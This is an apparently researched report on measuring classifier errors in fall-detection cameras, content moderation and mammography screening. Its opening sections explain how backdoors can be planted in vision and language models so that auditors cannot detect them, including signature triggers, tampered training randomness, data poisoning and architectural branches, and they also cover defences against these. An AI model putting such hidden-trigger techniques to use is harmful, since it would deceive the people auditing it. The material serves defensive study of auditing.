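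Comparing the two models is unlikely to reveal the attack, because the attack would cause a disagreement only about once in 250 days, among roughly 1,448 ordinary disagreements every day. But if the company phones the home whenever the models disagree, the person on the floor still gets help, so the second model can prevent most of the harm even if nobody learns about the cushion.

An auditor without a separately built model for comparison can train "student" models to imitate the suspect model on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the students learn the model's ordinary behaviour but probably not the planted one. TrojAI teams used statistical tests to look for differences between such students and the original. Reese and colleagues describe this as one of the most successful approaches when the auditor has few other models to compare.

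### What "undetectable" means

All these detection rates come from attacks that researchers built for testing, and a better-hidden behaviour might escape every method. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some planted behaviours can escape any efficient auditor, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

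A backdoor is undetectable to an auditor who can only query the model if no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so an auditor would have to forge one to find the hidden behaviour, however they chose their test images. The result therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this requires only the minimal assumption in cryptography, the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

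An auditor who reads the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of undetectability, where an auditor with the complete model still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove this is possible for two simple types of model. In both, the attacker uses the normal training procedure and the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

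| Auditor's access | Type of model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer | Finding a hidden group in a random network (planted clique) is hard |

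Later work extended the stronger guarantee to more kinds of neural network, but it relied on a much stronger assumption, that software can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works.

These results rule out a general test that can certify any model as clean, but an auditor may still be able to find a planted behaviour triggered by a printed cushion. The stronger proofs of 2022 cover much simpler models than those in modern cameras, and their triggers are tiny, exact changes to the input, such as changes to the last digits of a number. A lens and a noisy sensor would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of pixel values, so the attacker would need access to the digital image stream.

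### Do the lattice findings of November 2026 help auditors?

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about lattices appear to be very hard even for quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum method for some of these problems. If the method also solved the problems that the Fourier-feature result relies on, an auditor might be able to detect those backdoors.

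The method doesn't appear to affect the backdoor result. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the method exploits extra algebraic structure that makes some lattices more efficient to use in cryptography. The backdoor result relies on general lattices, which lack it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other findings in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks with ordinary computers, but those too apply to structured lattices.

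The lattice findings don't weaken the other two results either. A signature backdoor can use any secure signature scheme, including one not based on lattices, and the planted clique problem isn't a lattice problem.

### Attackers who can only poison the data

An attacker who can only poison training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. An auditor who has as many labelled examples and can also read the weights could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the auditor to learn this way would also be too hard for the model to learn, so the attacker could not plant it.

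Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's and the auditor's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof concerns reconstructing the rule and does not cover detecting that one exists. It also assumes that the auditor has examples of the trigger, which might come from deliberate attack tests or from investigating an incident. A company that deletes its footage immediately has no images from an incident, so it may never collect those examples.

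### Removing a behaviour without finding it

A company can try to remove a planted behaviour without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can sometimes be done just by querying the model, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The methods depend on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model.

A simple example is a task where the correct answer $g$ obeys $g(x) = g(x+r) - g(r)$ for every $r$. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, the auditor picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so the trigger in $x$ has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time, and the auditor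 can repeat the process and take the most common answer. Nobody knows a comparable rule for detecting falls, because adding two pictures of living rooms doesn't produce a picture whose correct answer is predictable.

Adding random noise to each image can disrupt a trigger if the auditor knows how large a change the attacker makes. But noise strong enough to hide a cushion would probably also hide a person. A little extra training doesn't always help either, since the 2022 paper shows that signature backdoors can survive it.

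More drastic retraining often works. A TrojAI method called selective amnesia first trains the model on clean images with random labels, until it forgets both its normal task and the planted one. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. For models like CLIP, *InverTune* (2025) instead reconstructs a trigger, uses it to find the parts of the model that react, and adjusts those parts. Reese and colleagues found that such repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

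The company also has to consider whether a repair would make the fleet miss other falls. If retraining lowers the fleet's sensitivity from 90% to 89.9%, the pipeline will miss about 20 more falls in the 200 days in which the cushion would hide one fall. Retraining would not be worthwhile if the company has no evidence of an attack, but it might be if the trigger could spread to thousands of homes.

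### Controlling the origin of data and weights

The alternative is to make tampering harder. The company can record where each batch of training images and each base model came from, and limit who may change them. It can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it audited, so that staff can tell if somebody replaces the file. A supplier's signature on an update confirms who sent it, but doesn't protect the company if the supplier or one of its employees is the attacker. The company would also need proof that each camera runs the approved file.

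A stricter approach is to verify the training itself. In principle, a supplier can prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those can be enough to plant a behaviour. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. It also helps only if the customer knows what the correct procedure is, and a company that hires a supplier for its expertise usually doesn't.

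Clean data and verified weights may not be enough if somebody has tampered with the model's design. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes hidden branches in a network that only certain inputs activate, so an auditor should check the model's structure too. The survey also reports near-perfect results for DeBackdoor, a method that helps auditors with little data search for triggers.

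The company would have to repeat its scans for every update. With monthly updates and a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, assuming the scans are independent. The company should therefore decide in advance how to handle a flagged update, for example by keeping the previous version on the cameras while staff investigate.

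## How content moderation measures its errors

Social media platforms also use models to screen far more images than their staff could view. When a model wrongly leaves a post up, it raises no alert, just as when a monitoring system misses a fall. But the platforms still have the posts and are allowed to view most of them, so they can estimate how much their systems miss.

### Sampling what people saw

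YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. That count can't show how many videos YouTube missed. The count would rise if YouTube's detection improved or if people uploaded more videos that break the rules.

Another common figure, the proactive rate, is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook it was over 97% in 2021, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that this rate doesn't show what the company misses. The rate covers only content that the platform or a user found, so it has the same flaw as a sensitivity calculated from the fall detectors' alerts alone.

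Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, the share of all views that were of violating content. Meta's *Prevalence* describes the method. A view happens when content appears on a user's screen. Staff sample views and check the whole post behind each one, including any parts the user didn't see. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views were of posts that broke the rules, prevalence is 0.2%. Somebody saw each of those posts, so the system either missed it or caught it too late.

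Sampling views gives a different result from sampling posts. Suppose a small platform has 1,000 posts with 100,000 views in total, and 10 of the posts break the rules. If each of those 10 was viewed once, prevalence, the share of views that are of rule-breaking posts, is 0.01%. If one of them had 4,991 views and the other nine had one each, prevalence is 5%. The share of posts that break the rules is 1% in both cases.

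Meta uses stratified sampling for some violations, taking more samples from places where they are more likely to appear. Very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, may appear too seldom in the sample for Meta to estimate more than an upper limit on how common they are.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, covers most of its rules at once. It fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Barnett (2021), a statistician whom Google hired to review the method, called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*.

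YouTube leaves out spam and livestreams when it measures these rates. Meta includes the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but not private conversations.

Wrongful removals need a separate sample, because users can't view a post after it is removed. According to Meta's *Precision*, staff re-review a sample of the content the company acted on and calculate the share that broke the rules. In the first half of 2026, that share averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

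The error rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at about one in ten pieces of content removed, but less than one in 1,000 pieces produced. Both figures can be true, just as most of the fleet's alerts are false despite its low false alarm rate.

### When the reviewers change or disagree

Prevalence can change without any change in what people see, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that a platform's software got worse. On Instagram, the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. YouTube reports a slight rise in its rate in 2025 after it tightened its rules on online gambling.

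The published intervals don't include uncertainty about reviewers' decisions. YouTube states that its 95% interval doesn't account for the quality of those decisions, which the company checks separately. Meta may have two people label the same sample and a third decide if they disagree.

The share of samples on which two reviewers agree is a poor measure of their reliability when violations are rare. Suppose they label 10,000 views:

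| | Second reviewer: violation | Second reviewer: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: violation | 12 | 8 |
| First reviewer: no violation | 8 | 9,972 |

They agree on 99.84% of the views, but two people who each flagged 20 views at random would agree on 99.60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It uses the same formula as error consistency, but compares the reviewers' labels instead of two models' mistakes:

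$$\kappa = \frac{0.9984-0.9960}{1-0.9960} \approx 0.6.$$

The reviewers agree on only 12 of the 28 views that either of them flagged. A third person could settle the other 16, but would never see a view that the first two had both labelled wrongly.

Pinterest now has a language model label the samples, which lets it measure prevalence every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method, which uses importance sampling based on views and a risk score. In three policy areas, adding the risk score produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports alone would have been a poor substitute.

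Even a few wrong labels can distort a low rate. If true prevalence is $\theta$, and the labeller recognises a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everything else, measured prevalence is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

If 0.1% of items violate a policy, and a model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other items, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Pinterest therefore has people check a random part of each day's sample. If measured prevalence suddenly rises, the model labels the same items again, and experts check those that affect the estimate most before the company accepts the rise as real.

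For the fall-detection fleet, this problem would be much worse. A reviewer who mistook one quiet room in 100,000 for a fall would record 144 false "missed falls" for every real one. If three reviewers decided by majority vote and their errors were independent, there would be one false case for about 230 real ones. But their errors might not be independent, because all three could mistake a dressing gown on the floor for a fallen person.

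Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. Its next report attributed a drop in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If the labelling method changed in the same period, some of the drop could come from that change. Labelling one older sample with both methods would show how much.

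### What appeals reveal

When a platform removes a post, its author usually finds out and can appeal. If the platform then restores the post, it has in effect admitted a mistake. Successful appeals therefore set a minimum for the overall error rate, though appeals are no better than complaints about missed falls for estimating the rate itself.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, explains how a platform can use successful appeals to estimate the minimum share of its removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong. It removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target, regardless of how many people didn't appeal. Some reversals may instead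 be goodwill gestures or depend on new evidence, but the platform still missed its target unless these make up more than 36% of the reversals.

A low number of reversals shows very little about accuracy. Users may not know they can appeal, or may have given up. The reviewer may misread the rules the same way as the software. A platform could also reduce the number by rejecting more appeals. The counts can be wrong too. YouTube first reported 31,183 reinstated videos for the third quarter of 2023, then corrected this to 26,483 because of bugs in its reporting system.

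User reports can similarly set an upper limit on the estimate of sensitivity. If the platform correctly removed at most a million posts, and confirmed reports identified 140,000 others that it had missed, its sensitivity is at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This works only if the million includes every violating post the platform removed, by whatever route.

Some outside bodies also hear complaints about missed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about removals and about potentially violating posts that platforms left up. But people can only complain about posts they have seen.

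### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A standard template, in force since July 2025, requires figures for accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity), along with the method used to calculate them. The largest platforms must report twice a year, and the first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

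Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
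| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's three figures for user content are arithmetically possible, though they look absurd. If all three describe the same content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules and the system caught almost none of that. Software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

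YouTube probably notices more violations than its low recall figure suggests. Its software generally passes suspicious content to human reviewers and removes it automatically only when the system is very confident. If YouTube counted only the automatic removals as catches, recall would be tiny even if its reviewers removed most of the rest. The template is confusing because it asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but calculating recall also requires looking at what the software didn't remove.

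Trujillo and colleagues found other problems that make the figures hard to compare. The largest platforms must break them down by official EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only 7 of the 24 languages. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions include only 170,000 such actions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had described the same contradiction before the new template, and criticized many platforms for not explaining how they compiled their statistics.

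The law also doesn't define "accuracy". As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. Appeals could then never show the figure to be wrong, and the platform could improve it by granting fewer of them. The law doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance either, so outsiders have none to check the results against.

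### Scanning private images for known abuse material

Private messages and photo libraries resemble the fleet's footage more closely, because staff can't freely sample them. Many companies scan such images for child sexual abuse material. Facebook, Instagram and Threads together sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the last quarter of 2025, and over 2 million of these were about shared photos and videos. Like removal counts, these numbers don't measure how much the companies missed.

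The usual method, hash matching, searches for copies of images that somebody has already identified. Software turns each known image into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of users' images. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A simple perceptual hash shrinks an image to 64 squares and records whether each is brighter or darker than average. Two images match if their 64-digit codes differ in, say, at most five places. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images.

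Hash matching can't find a new image, because the list contains no hash for it. Some companies therefore add classifiers, which can find new images but can also flag innocent ones. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google rejected his appeal, so a count of reversed decisions would not have included this case.

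In August 2021, Apple proposed a system that would have kept almost all photos hidden from its staff. An iPhone would calculate a perceptual hash of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and attach an encrypted record of the result. Apple would be able to open the records of matching photos only once an account had about 30 of them. Each match would contribute one share of a secret key, and 29 shares would reveal nothing about the key. An Apple employee would then check low-resolution copies of the matching photos before the company reported anyone.

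In Apple's tests, 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches. Apple cautiously assumed a much higher rate, one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have a 10% chance of at least one false match. The chance of 30 false matches would be far below Apple's stated limit of one account in a trillion per year. Even with five million photos, it would be below one in a trillion.

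This calculation assumes that false matches are independent. If one harmless photo matches by accident, 30 nearly identical photos from the same burst could match too. People could also create false matches deliberately. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted Apple's hashing software and made unrelated images with identical hashes. Apple planned to run a second, secret hash on its servers to detect such images.

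The threshold also increases the number of misses. Suppose an account holds 40 known images and the software has a 70% chance of recognising each one. With a threshold of one match, Apple would almost certainly find the account. With a threshold of 30, the chance would fall to about 31%. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 after strong criticism, much of it from people who feared governments would demand searches for other material.

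In the EU, a temporary law from 2021 allowed providers to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, but required them to report their error rates. In its first report on the law, in December 2023, the European Commission found that the providers' data weren't comparable. Some had based their error figures on appeals or reinstated accounts, which leave out everyone who didn't complain. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. A 2024 amendment introduced a standard form for the providers' reports.

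### Reports of files that nobody had opened

American courts have had to decide whether a hash match can stand in for a person's judgement. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies acting on their own. If a company has searched a file, the police may generally repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they don't go further. It is less clear what a company has searched if its software found a match but no employee opened the file.

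In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a detective opened two email attachments without a warrant after Google's software matched them to a list of image hashes. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit allowed this. A Google employee had viewed the same images before adding their hashes to the list, and the defendant didn't dispute that the matching was almost perfectly accurate. The court therefore considered it virtually certain that the detective would see what the employee had seen. The Fifth Circuit had reached a similar result in *United States v. Reddick* (2018).

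The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had reported four attachments with only a general label for what they showed, and an investigator opened them without a warrant. The court held that the investigator had learned more from the images than Google's report contained, and it overturned the conviction. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that the police needed a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because they had acted in good faith.

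Even the courts that accepted the match relied on a person having viewed the original image. When the pipeline reports a "fall", it is judging a scene that nobody has seen before, so accurate matching doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

### What a camera company could copy

The fall-detection company could measure failures by exposure, as platforms do with views. Suppose curtains block 5,000 of its 100,000 cameras, and the residents of those homes spend 16 hours a day in the room, compared with 4 hours in the other homes. The blocked cameras make up 5% of the total but miss 17% of the hours when somebody could fall. The company would have to get the hours from a survey or a motion sensor, because a blocked camera can't detect whether anyone is there.

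The company could also publish separate figures for false alarms and missed falls. It could count false alarms from carers' follow-up calls and give every household a simple way to report missed falls. A person who lives alone and gets up again without help may never tell anyone, so these reports would give only an upper limit on sensitivity. If the pipeline catches 90 falls a day and relatives report an average of 4 confirmed misses, sensitivity is at most 90 out of 94, or 96%. The true figure in this example is 90%, but the limit holds however many misses go unreported.

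Apple's threshold would be harder to copy, since a fall may appear in only one image and a system that waited for 30 matches could miss it. The platforms' other methods all require someone to look at content. To measure prevalence, reviewers must label the sampled posts, and Meta's use of contractors in Nairobi showed how unwelcome such reviewers can be when the footage comes from people's homes. Appeals work because the platform still has the post, but if a daughter complains that the camera missed her father's fall, the company has no image to review.

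## How medical imaging checks quality

Hospitals usually keep their scans and often learn later whether a patient was ill, so they can check earlier readings against the outcome. Breast screening is the closest parallel to fall detection because it also looks for something rare. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer on a mammogram (breast X-ray), the woman gets a normal result and nobody has a reason to look again.

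### Scanning a test object

To check an X-ray machine, staff scan a phantom, a plastic block containing imitation fibres, specks and lumps of known sizes. They then count how many are visible in the image. If the detector is failing, the faintest ones disappear. The check takes minutes and doesn't need a patient.

In *Automated quality control analysis for American College of Radiology (ACR) digital mammography*, a program did the counting about as well as human observers and gave more consistent scores, which helps staff track a machine for years. Some images taken at unusual exposure settings failed Australia's stricter criteria but passed the American ones, so a pass depends partly on the standard. None of the images were extremely poor, so it is uncertain how the program would handle images from a badly faulty machine.

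A phantom can show that a small lump would be visible on the image, but not that a radiologist would notice it.

### Double reading

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Norway, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists independently score each breast from 1 for normal to 5 for highly suspicious. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second radiologist can therefore catch something the first missed before the woman gets her result.

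*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* measured the benefit on 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers, and double reading caught 73.9%. If the second reader had been equally good, their misses had been independent, and the two had acted on every correct suspicion, they would have caught

$$1 - (1-0.637)^2 = 86.8\%.$$

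The gap suggests that the readers missed many of the same cancers, just as redundant models share errors. Some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone, because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within two years.

Second readers don't always work independently. In Britain, they can see the first reader's opinion, which may lead them to repeat a mistake.

### Audits of recalls and cancers found

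Breast screening services also monitor the share of women they call back (the recall rate) and the number of cancers they find per 1,000 women screened (the detection rate). According to *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, such audits are the main source of feedback for these services.

A change in the recall rate shows up quickly. A clinic that screens 1,000 women a month and recalls 5% of them will recall about 50, and that number typically varies by about 7 by chance. If the rate doubled, staff would notice within a month.

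A problem takes much longer to show up in the detection rate. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the same clinic finds about 8 a month. If it started missing a fifth of them, it would find 6 or 7, well within normal variation. Over a year, the count would fall from 96 to 77, a drop of about twice the typical variation of 10. Even then, the count could have fallen because fewer of the women had cancer.

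### Standard case sets

All radiologists and other readers in the UK's NHS breast screening programme must take PERFORMS, a test on mammograms with known outcomes. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues explain in *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* that biopsies confirmed the cancers in the set, and that the women with normal mammograms still had normal results three years later. Readers get their scores as soon as they finish. The organisers contact anyone with an unusually low score and offer training.

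Michalopoulou and colleagues gave 110 readers in six countries a test set with 38 scored cases, including cancer in 18 breasts. The readers caught 73.6% of the cancers on average, but individual results ranged from none to all. Three readers caught so few that they counted as statistical outliers. Scores on such tests correlate with performance in real screening, though a low score doesn't always mean that a reader performs poorly in practice. Readers know they are taking a test, and the sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

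According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the organisers also use the biopsy report to mark where each cancer is. This lets them check whether a reader or an AI model found the cancer itself, or recalled the woman because of something else.

### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman's screening result was normal and before her next screening. Larsen and colleagues count cancers found within two years of a normal result, as well as those found 6 to 24 months after a false alarm. With $D$ for cancers found at screening and $I$ for interval cancers, the programme's estimated sensitivity is

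$$\frac{D}{D+I}.$$

The screening service around Aberdeen, Scotland, found 450 cancers in 55,916 screenings between 2016 and 2019. Doctors diagnosed another 156 between screenings, so sensitivity was 450 out of 606, or 74%. Unlike double reading, counting cancers diagnosed between screenings can reveal those that both readers missed.

But an interval cancer may have grown after the screening, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Radiologists in Aberdeen looked back at the old mammograms, but because of delays during the pandemic they had classified only 86 of the 156 cases when researchers published the figures. In 58 cases, the mammogram showed no sign of cancer, and in 10 more the cancer was invisible even on later scans. It was possibly visible in hindsight in 15 cases and clearly visible in 3. British women have a mammogram every three years, so a full count of interval cancers takes at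 least that long.

### How an equipment upgrade tripled an AI's recalls

The Aberdeen figures come from a 2023 study in which researchers ran Mia, an AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on the stored mammograms, so its results did not affect any woman's care. Mia gives each screening a score between 0 and 1, and its preset threshold for a recall was 0.1117. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on images from this model of X-ray machine.

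At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 screenings in the test group, while the radiologists recalled about 5%. Something was obviously wrong, because fewer than 1% of screenings led to a cancer diagnosis.

The researchers gave Kheiron a separate sample with known outcomes, and the company proposed a threshold of 0.2938. The researchers then plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each of the five X-ray machines and saw a sudden jump on four of them. The jumps happened at different times, and the technical data stored with the images showed that each one coincided with a software upgrade on that machine.

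| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First radiologist's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First radiologist's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |

The researchers could detect this change by counting recalls, without knowing which women had cancer. On a machine that takes 1,000 mammograms a month, a rise from 10% to 30% means 300 recalls instead of 100, while chance typically moves the number by about 9. The pattern also suggested that the upgrade was the cause. Mia hadn't changed. If more of the women had been ill, the radiologists would probably have recalled more of them too, and the jumps wouldn't have matched the upgrade dates. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, didn't get the upgrade.

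The machines all met NHS quality standards, and the radiologists read the new images just as well as the old ones. A quality check designed for human readers can therefore miss a change that badly affects an AI model.

Kheiron needed mammograms with known outcomes to set the new threshold, because counting recalls couldn't show where it should be. There were too few cancer cases from after the upgrade, so Kheiron included 35 extra ones. It set thresholds of 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it.

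| | Recall rate | Cancers caught, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
| First radiologist | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women in the test group who were later diagnosed with interval cancers. Its recall rate was still above British screening's 9% limit, though that limit applies to two readers and a final decision between them, not to a single reader.

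An upgrade can also make some models more accurate and others less accurate. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested three models on breast ultrasound data from old and new imaging software. The AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate malignant cases from benign ones, rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for another, but fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for the third.

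Smaller changes than Aberdeen's may not be obvious on a graph. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) use a CUSUM chart for imaging models in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*. The same kind of running total could reveal a small drop in the fleet's alerts.

### Testing new versions of the AI

When AI suppliers update their products, hospitals can test each version on standard sets of cases. In 2025, British researchers reported testing two successive versions of Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial mammography model, on 600 PERFORMS cases. Over 1,200 human readers had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new version caught 88.7% of the cancers and correctly cleared 88.2% of the normal cases, while the human readers caught 83.2% and cleared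 79.0%.

A case set can give results as soon as the software has processed the images, but its images don't come from the hospital's own machines. The PERFORMS cases wouldn't have revealed the Aberdeen problem unless they included images from upgraded machines. Yan Chen, who worked on an earlier PERFORMS test of an AI model, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that changes in the operating environment can affect such models and that imaging centres need continuous monitoring.

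Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of another product, Transpara, on 117,709 Norwegian screenings. Transpara gives each screening a score from 1 to 10. The old version gave the highest score to 642 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version gave it to 689. For the 200 interval cancers, the totals were 90 and 89.

Those last two totals are nearly equal, but the new version raised 23 of the interval cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 others from it. A hospital that recorded only the number of top scores would have seen almost no difference, although the result changed for nearly a quarter of these women. To find such changes, the hospital has to run both versions on the same images.

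A Moscow programme described by Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* combined several of these checks. An AI model analysed more than 6,000 mammography examinations a month, and software logged cases where the model had failed to process some or all of the four standard images. An expert reviewed 80 random cases a month at the start and end of the monitoring period and after each update. Major changes to the model also required a new test on cases with known outcomes.

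Over two years and five months, the share of examinations with technical defects fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, and sensitivity on the test cases rose from 84% to 88%. The sensitivity figures are imprecise because the test included only 50 women with cancer. If the model detected 44 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 76% to 94%. Several members of the research team also worked for the model's developer.

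The model is now in routine use. Each month, software compares the model's findings on every scan with the radiologist's, and an expert reviews serious disagreements. This comparison can't detect a cancer that both the model and the radiologist missed. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that a biopsy would be a better standard than a radiologist's opinion.

### The long wait for Sweden's interval cancers

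The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in live breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a system called Transpara marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. About 90% of these mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so using the AI removed much of the protection a second reader provides.

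The trial's first results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without it, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

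A higher detection rate didn't prove that the AI group had fewer missed cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. The researchers therefore also had to wait for the interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published those results in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined:

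| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

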